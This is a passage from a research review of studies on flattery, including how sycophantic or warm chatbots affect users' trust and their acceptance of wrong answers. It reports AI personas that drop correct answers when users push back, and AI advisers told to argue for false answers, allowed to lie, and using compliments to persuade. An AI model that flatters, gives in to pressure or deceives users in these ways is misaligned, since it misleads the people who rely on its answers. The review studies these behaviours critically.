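In the second experiment, a candidate for political office addressed either students or farmers. The researchers excluded 41 of the 175 student participants because they couldn't remember which audience he was addressing. The remaining 134 rated him more highly when he flattered his audience, whichever audience it was. The effect was barely statistically significant and accounted for about 3% of the variation in ratings. Participants' suspicion averaged 3.8 out of 7 and did not vary reliably with the flattery or the audience. This is some evidence against the idea that onlookers always see through flattery, though the study could have missed a modest difference in suspicion.

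Cavazza and Guidetti also checked how closely people had read. In the first experiment, students who saw either flattering version of the speech remembered more of it than those who saw the plain version, although they didn't write down more thoughts about it. In the second, flattery didn't reliably change how long people took to complete the questionnaire. Neither result fits the prediction that praise makes people read carelessly. However, the speeches contained no planted errors, and a reader can remember a claim without asking whether it is true.

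### Flattered chief executives

Park, Westphal and Stern (2011) came closest to studying costly mistakes, and they did so outside the laboratory. In *Set up for a Fall*, they examined whether flattery makes the heads of large American companies overconfident, and whether the overconfident ones then stick with failing strategies. One manager they interviewed recalled telling a chief executive, "you've got great judgment when it comes to strategy", which is almost what the assistant told the saver.

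The researchers surveyed chief executives in January 2001 and used answers from 451 of them, along with answers from 3,135 directors and senior managers who dealt with these executives, most of them at other companies. They asked the directors and managers how often in the past year they had complimented the executive in a way that slightly exaggerated his or her insight, or had stressed shared opinions when they did not fully agree. On average, they reported 3.64 exaggerated compliments on strategy and 3.31 cases of exaggerated agreement. The executives' own accounts of how often people had praised and agreed with them closely matched these reports.

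The researchers measured overconfidence as the difference between executives' ratings of their own strategic judgement and leadership and their colleagues' ratings of the same qualities. Executives who received more flattery and agreement overrated themselves more, with a correlation of 0.24. The colleagues' ratings were almost unrelated to how much flattery the executives received, so the gap came mainly from how highly the executives rated themselves. When their companies were doing worse than competitors, executives who overrated themselves changed strategy less over the next two years. Strategy meant how the company divided its spending, how much it borrowed and how many lines of business it was in.

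Park and colleagues also found that companies that changed less went on to perform worse, and that poor performance made the board more likely to dismiss the chief executive. They estimated that in companies already doing badly, a typical increase in flattery (one standard deviation) ultimately raised the likelihood of dismissal by 64%. If 10% of these executives would otherwise have lost their jobs, about 16% would lose them after such an increase.

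The survey provides stronger evidence than a simple correlation because the researchers tested other explanations. Flattered executives reported receiving as much negative information as the others, and allowing for this did not change the result, which suggests that they were overconfident and not just badly informed because flatterers hid bad news. To check whether overconfident people attract flattery, the researchers repeated the analysis on 313 executives whose overconfidence they had measured a year earlier, and the result held. It also held when they allowed for a measure of narcissism.

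The study's statistical controls can't replace random assignment, because they remove only the differences that researchers think to measure, and researchers measure some of those imperfectly. For example, a stubborn executive could teach colleagues to agree with him and also refuse to change course, even if their agreement had no effect on his decisions. The study also combined compliments and agreement in a single score, because people who did one tended to do the other, so it can't show whether praise alone would make an executive overconfident.

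The study also differs from the saver's case in that most of the executives already felt responsible for the failing strategy, and their colleagues weren't recommending it as outside advisers. The colleagues' compliments may have made it harder for the executives to see that the strategy wasn't working. This is closer to an assistant endorsing a user's own mistake than to an assistant persuading her of a new one. The study had no fixed standard for a wrong decision in each company, because changing strategy is not always the right response to poor results.

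Favourable press coverage also seemed to go with less change, but the relationship disappeared once the researchers controlled for colleagues' flattery. They suggest that executives respect other executives' opinions of their strategy more than journalists'. Among the poorly performing companies, the link between flattery and inaction was stronger when the flattery was more sophisticated. Stern and Westphal had earlier found that managers disguise compliments, for instance by presenting them as requests for advice. If the same holds for other kinds of adviser, a subtle compliment from a source the user considers expert should be more of a concern than a gushing one from a source she doesn't.

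### What these studies measured

The studies fall into four groups by outcome, and some belong to more than one.

| Outcome | Studies | Difference from accepting wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Liking, or a good opinion of the flatterer | Gordon; Vonk; Campbell and Kirmani; Cavazza and Guidetti; *Sincere praise and flattery* | People can like a flatterer without believing what the flatterer tells them |
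| Compliance | Grant, Fabrigar and Lim; Seiter; Leiden Psychology Blog | People can do a favour without believing any claim |
| Intention to buy, vote or recommend | Chan and Sengupta (2010); Cavazza and Guidetti; W. P. Carey School of Business | The intention need not rest on a false claim |
| Judgement | Park and colleagues | The executives persisted with a strategy they already had |

None of these studies tested whether flattery made people more likely to take advice that the researchers knew to be wrong.

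## Experiments on how users rate machines that praise them

In the 1990s a group of researchers began repeating social psychology experiments with a computer in place of one of the people. Johnson and Gardner (2005), in *Effects of Team-Based Computer Interaction*, describe how such experiments take an established finding, such as that people like those who flatter them, and test whether it still holds when the flatterer is a computer. In theory, people respond to computers socially even when they know they are dealing with a machine. If that is right, much of the evidence on flattery between people should also apply to chatbots.

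### Praise from simple programs

Fogg and Nass (1997), in *Silicon sycophants*, tested flattery from a computer on 41 people. *コンピュータのメッセージがユーザーの気分と行為選択に及ぼす効果*, a Japanese paper on computer messages and mood, describes the task as a guessing game. Each participant thought of an animal, and the computer asked yes-or-no questions about it before guessing what it was. During the game, participants received sincere praise, flattery or generic feedback.

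People in the flattery group knew that the computer's compliments were unrelated to their performance. They still reported a better mood and rated their own performance, the interaction and the computer more highly than people who received generic feedback did. People who received sincere praise responded similarly to the flattery group. With only about 14 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between sincere praise and flattery, so it is better evidence that flattery improves ratings than that sincerity doesn't matter.

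Chan and Sengupta's students discounted a department store's compliments once they had time to think, whereas Fogg and Nass's participants still rated the computer favourably, possibly because the computer, unlike the store, had no obvious motive for its compliments. Participants also had little reason to resist the compliments, because nothing in the game depended on believing the computer. Believing it did matter in the trivia game that Lee (2008) later used, in which players knew that the computer might give them wrong answers.

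Johnson and Gardner summarise a 2004 experiment they ran with Janet Wiles, in which flattery from a computer affected only people with a lot of computing experience. After being flattered, these people felt better, rated the computer's performance more highly and tended to believe it was telling the truth, which probably means they believed the compliments. Most computer users in an informal survey had expected inexperienced people to be more affected, because they thought experienced people would see the computer as a tool.

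Johnson and Gardner found the same split in an experiment on teamwork, which involved no flattery. They compared 60 students who worked alone, in a team of people, or in a team that included the computer. The full sample showed no differences. Among the 28 experienced students, those with the computer as a team-mate rated its information lower and ended up further from its suggestions. Dividing a small sample after finding no overall difference can easily produce chance patterns, although the earlier experiment gave the researchers a reason to look. If the result is real, treating a computer as a social partner can sometimes make people follow it less.

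In *Affective Feedback from Computers and its Effect on Perceived Ability and Affect*, Mishra (2006) used a computer to repeat a 1986 study in which praise and blame from a person had paradoxical effects on students' views of their own ability. Praise for an easy success, for example, can be discouraging because it suggests that the person giving it didn't expect much. Mishra's participants also responded to the computer's praise and blame, but they took both at face value and seemed unwilling to think about the reasons for them. A saver whose human adviser calls an ordinary plan exceptional might wonder why, and conclude that he takes her for a beginner. If Mishra is right, she is less likely to wonder this about a computer, though people who have read about flattering chatbots may be warier than students were in 2006.

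### Compliments from a chatbot that changes its mind

Unlike these programs, modern chatbots can adjust their opinions to the user's as the conversation goes on. Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, varied this separately from compliments. They had 224 American adults discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, for about six minutes on average. The chatbot began with a neutral overview and then asked for the participant's opinion. An adaptive version then took the participant's side and played down the opposing arguments, while a consistent version kept giving both sides. Both versions came in complimentary and neutral forms.

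Participants then rated how authentic the chatbot seemed by saying how much they agreed with several statements, including one that it was pretending in order to please its users. The scores below are out of 7, and a higher score means the chatbot seemed more authentic.

| Chatbot's manner | Adapted to the participant's opinion | Kept giving both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
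| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Coming round to the participant's view made the complimentary chatbot seem less authentic and the neutral one more authentic. Compliments went with higher authenticity scores when the chatbot stayed balanced and lower scores when it adapted. This pattern was statistically reliable (p = 0.033) but accounted for only about 2% of the variation in scores. Participants who found the chatbot more authentic also trusted it more, which is how the researchers link this result to trust. Separately, compliments gave participants a stronger sense of human contact (4.10 against 3.56 out of 7), and participants who felt that contact trusted the chatbot more.

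This is one of the few experiments to vary compliments and agreement independently, but it did not separate them completely. The researchers told the complimentary chatbot to be warm and encouraging and gave it sample phrases, including "You're absolutely right!", which expresses agreement and so conflicts with giving a balanced account of both sides. The neutral chatbot was also more formal. Participants barely noticed the difference in manner, rating the complimentary chatbot 4.97 out of 7 and the neutral one 4.81 on a scale of words such as "friendly", "polite" and "complimentary".

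In the University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* (2026), Sun says that people can often recognise excessive flattery, but that a chatbot's quiet change of opinion is much harder to detect. The ratings show only that people found the quiet change authentic. They may not have noticed it, or they may have thought the chatbot had accepted a good point they had made.

*When Flattery Backfires* (Sun, Liao and Yang, 2026) reports an experiment in which a brand's AI agent recommended products to 167 people and flattered them either a lot or a little. The more flattering agent seemed warmer but less authentic, and both impressions were linked to what people thought of the brand and whether they intended to buy. The results were much the same for luxury and mass-market brands. A company that made its agent more flattering could therefore gain or lose sales, depending on which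 impression was stronger.

### Agreement on factual questions

Carro (2024), in *Flattering to Deceive*, used questions with correct answers, such as the month in which Napoleon died, rather than matters of opinion such as self-driving cars, so the chatbot could be plainly wrong. Fifty people used standard ChatGPT, and another 50 used a version that Carro had designed to agree with whatever they said. Participants gave a first answer to each of three questions, then a final answer after a chance to consult the assistant. They had to use it for the first question but could ignore it for the other two.

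In the standard group, 47 people (94%) used the assistant and followed it on all three questions, compared with 29 (58%) in the sycophantic group. Self-reported trust rose in the standard group and fell in the sycophantic group. Despite the paper's title, Carro varied the assistant's agreement with factual answers, not its praise, and she acknowledges that the agreement was highly exaggerated. She also excluded 70 people, some because they had not followed instructions and others because the sycophantic assistant had answered accurately. Only the sycophantic group could lose people for the second reason, so the two groups may no longer have been comparable.

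The 94% and the 58% are also difficult to treat as rates of accepting advice. Suppose a participant guesses that Napoleon died in March. Standard ChatGPT should tell her that it was May, so following it means changing her answer. The sycophantic version tells her that March is right, so following it means keeping her answer. If she ignores the sycophantic version, she will probably still say March. Carro's measure would count her as trusting the sycophantic version if she followed it and distrusting it if she ignored it, even though she gave the same wrong answer either way.

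### Approval and accuracy

Carro's participants lost trust in an assistant that agreed too much, but in Naveed and Fain's *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), the assistant that agreed least received the lowest ratings. The researchers gave one OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, four personas. They instructed the objective persona to put accuracy ahead of agreement while remaining respectful. The soft-sycophantic persona was supportive and disagreed only gently, and the hard-sycophantic persona put agreement ahead of the truth. The default persona had no special instructions.

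Naveed and Fain ran the personas through standard tests before involving any users. The first two columns of figures come from different sets of questions, so figures are comparable within each column but not between the two. The last column shows how often feedback on a piece of work became more positive when the user said they really liked it. With ties excluded, 50% would mean the remark made no difference.

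| Persona | Accuracy on neutral questions | Accuracy after a user repeatedly disagreed | Replies that validated the user | More positive feedback on work the user liked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% | 50.1% | 65.2% |
| Default | 54.3% | 59.6% | 78.4% | 94.7% |
| Soft-sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% | 94.3% | 91.6% |
| Hard-sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% | 94.3% | 90.4% |

The objective persona was no more accurate than the others on neutral questions, but it was more accurate when someone pushed it towards a wrong answer. An objective assistant would therefore be more likely to keep to the right answer if the saver insisted that each IRA has its own limit. But if she simply asked about the rule and the assistant had it wrong, the results on neutral questions give no reason to think an objective persona would help.

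In the first user study, 200 Americans talked with one of the four personas about a four-day working week, a ban on single-use plastics and social media moderation. They rated the objective persona lower than the other three for respect and satisfaction. Its average trust rating was 3.73 out of 5, compared with 4.26 for the default, a difference of about half a point after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.78). Neither sycophantic persona was rated reliably higher than the default on any of these measures, seemingly because the default was already so agreeable.

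Naveed and Fain call the mismatch an accuracy-approval gap. The accuracy scores came from automated tests, while the ratings came from conversations about policy, where no answer was correct, so the gap doesn't mean that people preferred wrong answers. People may also have disliked how the objective persona disagreed, rather than the disagreement itself. The study does show that users can rate the version most resistant to pressure below another version, which is a problem for any company that uses such ratings to choose between versions.

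Despite the lower ratings, there was no detectable difference between the four personas in how often people changed their minds, which they did in about 37% of discussions. The objective persona seemed more likely to reduce people's confidence, which fell in 13.9% of discussions with it and 3.6% of those with the default. However, the overall comparison between personas narrowly missed significance after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

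The second study had 198 people draft two emails, get feedback from the assistant at least twice and revise. One email was a complaint about receiving the wrong headphones and the other about noisy neighbours. Praise for a weak draft could plausibly lead a writer to stop too soon, and there was some sign of this. People added about 15 words after feedback from the objective persona, compared with 7 after feedback from the soft-sycophantic one. But another AI model, which graded them blind, found no reliable difference in the quality of the final emails. Naveed and Fain suggest that the emails may have been too easy for better feedback to matter.

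### Personal advice

*맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) describes an experiment that the psychologists Braden Hall and William Hart published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in October 2026. Each of the 438 participants chose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with a chatbot that validated their views, one that challenged them, or a popular model with its default settings.

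People liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, and they wrote longer replies that developed their thoughts further. The default chatbot's results were close to the validating one's for liking, enjoyment and the effort people put into thinking. Lee points out that the experiment measured how much people felt they had learned and how much they wrote, not whether they made better decisions.

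Results from one conversation may also not hold over months of use. The longest experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* divided 1,364 Americans into four groups, which used a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about possibly unwise things they had done or were considering, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

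Each week the researchers asked participants how inclined they were to take personal problems to the chatbot and to friends and family. The gap between the two was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group, a small effect (0.19 standard deviations) that appeared early and lasted. By the end, people in the sycophantic group were nearly as inclined to consult the chatbot as to consult friends and family. Feeling understood accounted statistically for more than half of the effect, but greater certainty about their own views did not explain it.

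The sycophantic group also reported stronger intentions to act on the chatbot's advice, which is the closest these studies came to measuring acceptance. However, the chatbot affirmed what people already thought, so many may have meant only that they would follow their own plans. There was also no fixed standard for which plans were mistakes.

A separate experiment in the same paper suggests that people don't favour such a chatbot for the quality of its information. After one conversation, 391 people rated a sycophantic chatbot well above a neutral one for emotional support and for recognising their strengths, but almost the same for practical advice and new perspectives. In another experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without knowing which was which, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say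 that it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

### Why the findings on trust conflict

The results differ partly because participants wanted different things from the assistant. Carro's participants were checking a fact, and an assistant that confirms every guess is useless for that. In a discussion of plastics or of a quarrel, agreement has no obvious downside and can even look like good judgement, as it did to Pescetelli and Yeung's participants when they had no feedback. This would explain why trust fell in Carro's study but rose in Cheng and colleagues' (2025), where a sycophantic model discussed people's personal conflicts with them.

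How obvious the sycophancy is also matters. Carro's assistant was a custom version that agreed with everything, and many participants recognised it as abnormal. In the group that never learned the correct answers, most of those who followed it throughout said that it was unreliable because it kept agreeing with them. Sun and Wang's adaptive chatbot showed its sycophancy more subtly, by presenting both sides at first and then dropping one. They theorise that adding a compliment to this makes people suspect a motive. That fits the research on persuasion, but they have to explain how compliments that participants barely noticed could have had that effect.

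The choice of baseline can create or hide a difference in ratings. If the default chatbot is already agreeable, as it was for Naveed and Fain and for Hall and Hart, comparing it with a more sycophantic version will show little difference. Comparing a sycophantic chatbot with a challenging one will show a larger difference, but part of it may come from people's dislike of being challenged. To avoid both problems, the three-week study used a second AI pass to remove any validating language from the neutral chatbot's replies. Carro found a large difference from default ChatGPT, probably because the default corrects plain factual errors even if it is agreeable about opinions.

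None of these comparisons isolates praise. The two closest are the brand experiment, which varied how flattering the agent was, and Sun and Wang's, which combined compliments with warmth and informality. Both found that compliments could improve one impression of the machine while damaging another. Fogg and Nass found only benefits, but their computer didn't offer opinions or sell anything.

### Trust ratings and the acceptance of errors

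A trust rating measures how users judge the assistant as a whole, not whether they accept a particular piece of advice. The saver could trust the assistant a good deal and still look up the contribution limit because $7,500 is at stake, or she could think it unreliable and follow its advice anyway because she has no better idea and wants to be finished. A rating also can't show whether she has become worse at spotting errors. Testing that takes an experiment that scores people's answers when the assistant is sometimes wrong.

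Questionnaires also use "trust" to cover different things. Sun and Wang's participants rated whether the chatbot was reliable and expert, but also whether they would feel a sense of loss if they could no longer use it, which is a question about attachment. People can also judge reliability and expertise on the wrong evidence. According to the review *Why we believe chatbots*, trust in chatbots tends to follow fluency, confidence and responsiveness more than accuracy.

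In several of these experiments, users' trust in the assistant did not match its effect on their judgement. Sun and Wang found no overall change in attitudes to self-driving cars, though this average could hide supporters and sceptics moving in opposite directions. Naveed and Fain's participants trusted the objective persona less than the default but changed their opinions about as often with either. The Decoder reports a similar result from later work by Cheng and colleagues, where a warmer style affected people's moral trust in the model but had no significant effect on how much they thought they were at fault. In Carro's study, the clearest case, sixteen people who never saw the correct answers followed the sycophantic assistant on all three questions, yet 15 of them said afterwards that its responses were neither reliable nor accurate.

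## Experiments that pair a friendly or flattering tone with wrong answers

Three studies from 2026 come closer to the saver's situation because they recorded whether people adopted answers the researchers knew were wrong. In the most relevant comparisons, the chatbot introduced the error, as the saver's assistant did.

### A warm chatbot that was wrong half the time

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) asked 199 people six factual questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. Each question had four possible answers, and a chatbot had already suggested one of them. The chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, answered three randomly chosen questions correctly and the other three incorrectly. Participants could question it further, search the web or consult another AI system, and a browser extension logged the pages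 they opened.

The researchers also randomly assigned each participant a neutral or a warm chatbot. They had the warm chatbot rewrite the neutral answers, so that only the style would differ. Every warm answer opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional language, and closed with a friendly offer to explore the topic together. The opening praised participants for questions that the researchers had written or chosen. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of warmth from the effect of the compliment. Participants rated the warm chatbot 5.66 out of 7 for warmth and the neutral one 4.78, so even the neutral one seemed fairly friendly.

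When the chatbot was wrong, the odds that a participant would choose its answer were about twice as high with the warm version as with the neutral one. Yazan and colleagues give estimates from a statistical model, not raw percentages for the two groups. For a participant who was average on the other measures and whose first answer from the chatbot had been wrong, the model implies about a 35% chance of choosing a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot and a 53% chance with the warm one.

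The table compares the two versions on each outcome. An odds ratio of 1 means warmth made no difference, and the 95% ranges are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Outcome | Odds ratio, warm against neutral | 95% range | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the chatbot's answer when it was wrong | 2.1 | 1.1 to 3.9 | 0.030 |
| Chose the chatbot's answer when it was right | 1.9 | 0.97 to 3.8 | 0.057 |
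| Chose the chatbot's answer, all questions | 1.6 | 0.9 to 2.7 | 0.077 |
| Found the right answer when the chatbot was wrong | 0.7 | 0.4 to 1.3 | 0.347 |
| Opened a web page that was not an AI source | 0.6 | 0.1 to 3.1 | 0.502 |
| Opened another AI source | 1.3 | 0.3 to 5.7 | 0.751 |

Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth matters most when the chatbot is wrong, because only the result for wrong answers was statistically significant by the usual threshold. But the ratios for wrong and right answers are almost the same, and both p-values were close to the threshold. The data fit a simpler account at least as well, in which warmth makes people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, as it would if they judged answers partly by how much they liked the chatbot.

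### More agreement without a clear loss of accuracy

More people accepted wrong suggestions from the warm chatbot than from the neutral one, but the fall in accuracy was small enough to be chance. These results can both be true because each question had three wrong options. Suppose 100 people see a wrong suggestion from the neutral chatbot, and 40 accept it, 35 find the right answer and 25 pick another wrong answer. With the warm chatbot, 50 might accept the suggestion, 32 find the right answer and 18 pick another wrong one. Ten more people accept the suggestion, but only three fewer answer correctly, because the other seven would have been wrong anyway.

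The study was also too small to rule out a real loss of accuracy. The range in the table runs from a drop of more than half in the odds of a right answer to a modest rise. Noise also came from one question, which asked when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. The researchers counted 2009 (France) as correct and 2000 (Estonia) as wrong, but they acknowledge that sources disagree and that the answer depends on the exact wording. Participants did worse on this question than on any other, and some who followed the chatbot's "wrong" answer had a reasonable case for it.

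Warmth also had no detectable effect on checking, although the estimates are too imprecise to show that it had none. People mostly followed their own habits. For every one of the six questions, 82 participants opened at least one ordinary web page, while 63 never opened any. Yazan and colleagues suggest that warmth influenced people later, when they had to choose between the conflicting answers they had found, and that they didn't notice its influence. Only seven participants mentioned the chatbot's manner when explaining how they had decided whether to trust it, and four of them treated it as a reason for distrust. But others may have noticed the cheerful tone without mentioning it.

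Two choices in the analysis make the main estimate less secure. First, the researchers excluded anyone who followed the chatbot on every question and finished in under five minutes. That is reasonable if those people weren't trying, but some of them may have been the trusting users the study was about, and the warm chatbot could have produced more of them. Second, the model adjusts for how much participants trusted chatbots and how hard they thought each question was for the chatbot, both of which the researchers measured after participants had seen its answers. If warmth changed those opinions, the adjustment could hide part of its effect or distort it. The result is a good reason to run a larger experiment, but it doesn't settle the question, because the p-value is 0.030 and the other models of people's answers showed no significant effect.

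### A friend, a health department and the same questions

In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026) tested four chatbot designs on 61 community health workers in rural Rajasthan, India. These workers, known as ASHAs, are women who advise their neighbours on pregnancy, vaccination and child health. The workers read mock-ups of WhatsApp exchanges in which a chatbot answered a health question, and said whether they would follow the advice. About half of the answers were wrong.

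Info-Bot simply stated the advice, and ASHA-Bot attributed it to a percentage of local health workers. ASHA-Friend-Bot told a colleague's story, such as what "Radhika, an ASHA in your area" had said about a vaccine. Health-Dept-Bot cited official guidelines under the department's emblem. Some questions had clear answers, such as when to give a tuberculosis vaccine. For others, the official answer was hard to apply, such as when a mother wanted to give birth in a clinic but her family objected.

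| Chatbot | Clear question, right advice accepted | Clear question, wrong advice accepted | Difficult question, right advice accepted | Difficult question, wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Info-Bot | 81.8% | 55.6% | 85.7% | 53.3% |
| ASHA-Bot | 86.7% | 57.1% | 71.4% | 80.0% |
| ASHA-Friend-Bot | 75.0% | 90.0% | 93.8% | 100% |
| Health-Dept-Bot | 90.5% | 9.1% | 88.9% | 7.1% |

On the clear questions, the workers accepted the friend's wrong advice in 18 of 20 decisions (90%) and the health department's in 1 of 11 (9.1%). The samples are small, so the true rates are very uncertain. The friend's could plausibly be as low as 68%, and the department's as high as 41%. But those ranges don't overlap, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

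Friendliness accounted for less than half of the 81-point gap. Compared with the plain Info-Bot, the friend raised acceptance of wrong advice by about 34 points, while the department lowered it by about 46 because its official voice made people more careful. Some workers described both effects in interviews. One said she knew the right answer but slowed down when she read the official wording, compared the two and saw the mistake. Another said the friend had confirmed something she did every day, so she gave it "a quick yes".

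The chatbots also differed in name, picture and claimed source as well as tone, and this changed what a wrong answer meant. The department chatbot's wrong answer about a family that objects to a clinic birth was that official guidelines tell workers not to insist, which anyone who remembered her training could recognise as false. The friend chatbot's wrong answer was that a colleague had stopped trying to persuade the family, which could easily have happened. A worker who accepted it may have been trusting a colleague's experience, which Wadhwa and colleagues say usually serves these workers well.

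None of the designs was built around praising the worker, so the study provides little evidence about flattery. It is better evidence that a familiar voice can increase acceptance of errors without increasing acceptance of good advice. On the clear questions, workers accepted less of the friend's correct advice than of anyone else's, although the difference was well within chance. The researchers also didn't perfectly balance the individual questions across the four designs, and with only 11 or 20 decisions in a cell, one unusually easy question could shift the result. Workers were also saying what they would do after reading a single static message, whereas in real use they could have asked the chatbot a follow-up question or phoned a colleague.

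The workers mostly preferred the designs whose errors they were worse at catching. When they saw the designs in pairs, they chose the friend in 53 of its 61 comparisons and the department in only 11 of its 61. Yazan and colleagues cite a similar mismatch in a 2025 experiment by Takayanagi and colleagues, in which users trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more even though its guidance was objectively worse. The saver might make the same choice between two assistants. But extroversion isn't praise, and the advisers differed in both personality and quality of guidance, so the experiment can't show whether people would accept the same bad advice more readily from a more sociable adviser.

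### Advisers that are always wrong

In the studies so far, nobody told participants during the task whether the chatbot had been right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such feedback matters. In four experiments, participants answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. One question was whether large or small nuts end up on top when someone shakes a container of both. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again.

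The adviser was usually an AI model, GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth. The researchers told it which answer to argue for. In their published instructions, they also allowed it to lie and asked it to build rapport. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The fifth conversation tested whether this record affected people's willingness to follow its advice. In that conversation, it always disagreed with the participant's original answer. The table shows how often participants adopted the AI adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

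| Experiment | Told the correct answer after each conversation? | Adviser previously always right | Previously right half the time | Previously never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (106 students) | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| 3 (97 students) | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |
| 4 (140 adults) | Yes | 90% | 55% | Not tested |

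Experiment 3 is the clearest test of wrong advice. The final question was the one that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Without feedback, the adviser's record made no detectable difference. An adviser that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded 48% of participants to give up their correct answer, compared with 38% for one that had been right four times, but this difference could well be chance (p = 0.351). With feedback, the record made a large difference, and the adviser that had always been wrong persuaded only 21%.

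Without feedback, Pescetelli and Yeung's participants trusted advisers who agreed with them. Jones and colleagues removed that clue by having the adviser agree with two of the participant's first four answers and disagree with the other two, whatever its accuracy. Their participants still noticed bad arguments to some extent. In Experiment 2, they judged that the adviser who had always been right made fewer errors than the others, yet they followed all the advisers about equally often. Even with feedback, people in Experiment 1 rated the always-wrong adviser 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but 61% adopted its next answer. As in the experiments on trust ratings, people followed an adviser despite having a low opinion of it, here on questions where they had little confidence in their own answer.

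Participants didn't need to build up trust before they relied on the AI. In the first conversation of Experiment 4, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the people it disagreed with, while human advisers persuaded 50%. Feedback mainly lowered trust that was already high. The saver therefore has little reason to trust the assistant less until she learns that the tax rule was false.

These rates probably overstate what happens with an ordinary assistant. The adviser was instructed to persuade, whereas an assistant that gets a tax rule wrong normally has no such instruction. Participants also earned nothing extra for being right, and the researchers measured their beliefs immediately after the conversation. On the other hand, in some conversations GPT-4.5 stopped defending its assigned answer and described it as wrong, which would have lowered its success rate.

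### Flattery in the adviser's messages

Jones and colleagues also analysed the advisers' messages and found that flattery was the strategy most strongly associated with success. They used another AI model, GPT-5.5, to label 3,563 conversations for 14 features, including mathematical arguments, appeals to authority and false statements. They defined flattery as complimenting the person's intelligence or reasoning, and gave the labelling model the examples "you're spot on!", "great logic!" and "you're really sharp".

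By the definitions used here, all of these are praise, but "you're spot on!" is also agreement. The label didn't require the compliment to be undeserved, so some of the labelled compliments may not have been flattery. Two people independently labelled 140 of the conversations and agreed only moderately on flattery (0.53, close to the 0.58 for the two teachers who judged praise for Vennemeyer and colleagues). The AI advisers flattered in 32.7% of their conversations and the human advisers in 3.4%.

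The analysis covered conversations in which an AI adviser argued against the participant's original answer. The adviser's odds of success were 1.55 times as high when it used flattery, and 1.83 times as high after adjusting for its other strategies and for whether the participant had disagreed or asked probing questions. If an adviser would otherwise succeed half the time, these ratios correspond to success rates of about 61% and 65%. Misleading statements were the only other strategy that still predicted success after the adjustment.

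These estimates adjust for whether the adviser was defending a true or a false answer, but Jones and colleagues don't report a separate estimate for false answers, which is what matters most for the saver. The association could be equally strong for true and false answers, or stronger for either.

The association is also only a correlation, because advisers chose whom to flatter and when. If a participant writes "oh, I see, so it would be the larger ones", the adviser may reply "you're spot on!", and the compliment then follows the change of mind instead of causing it. The data suggest that advisers did respond to participants in this way. They flattered more when the participant had agreed with them from the start. Phrases such as "I get why you'd think that, but..." were associated with much lower success, probably because advisers used them on people who were already resisting. The link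 between these phrases and lower success disappeared in the combined analysis.

To reduce this problem, Jones and colleagues analyzed only the adviser's first message. They adjusted for the length of the participant's opening message, whether it was a question or a statement, and whether it contained disagreement or probing. When the adviser's first message contained flattery, the odds of success were 2.49 times as high, equivalent to a rise from 50% to about 71%. This is the study's best evidence that flattery came before persuasion. But the participant always wrote first, so the adviser had already seen some of their tone and willingness to listen. It could also see its earlier conversations with the same person. If it complimented people who had been easy to convince before, flattery would predict success even if the compliments had no effect.

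On the same questions, GPT-5 flattered in 8% of its conversations and GPT-4.5 in 40%. After four correct answers, GPT-5 still persuaded over 90% of the people it disagreed with in the fifth conversation, so persuasion on this scale doesn't require flattery. The researchers say that establishing a causal effect would require random assignment. None of these studies varied praise alone while keeping the wrong advice the same.

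### Who resists wrong advice

The studies report which people were harder to persuade across both friendly and less friendly versions of a chatbot. This provides some evidence about who resists a chatbot's errors, but little about who resists flattery. To learn that, researchers would have to show that a compliment affects some people less than others.

Jones and colleagues measured people's "need for cognition", or liking for effortful thinking, by asking whether they agreed with statements such as "I would rather do something that requires little thought". In the first three experiments, each standard deviation increase in need for cognition went with a drop of 3.9 percentage points in the adviser's success. This small effect narrowly missed significance after the researchers corrected for testing ten traits, although the matching result for changes in confidence remained significant. The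 pattern fits the elaboration likelihood model, in which people who enjoy thinking examine arguments more closely. However, the analysis combined true and false advice, so these people may also have been harder to persuade when the adviser was right.

Participants who reported more study of physics, logic or probability did better on the initial questions in those fields but were no harder to persuade. Confidence in a particular answer did protect people, mainly when the answer was right. The model predicts that an AI adviser would talk 82% of people out of a correct answer they were 50% sure of, and 60% out of one they were 90% sure of. For people who began with a wrong answer, the figure fell only from 83% to 77%. See and colleagues raised a different kind of confidence, which had no connection with what people knew. A compliment such as "exceptional judgement" would probably produce that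 less useful kind. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy, since 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

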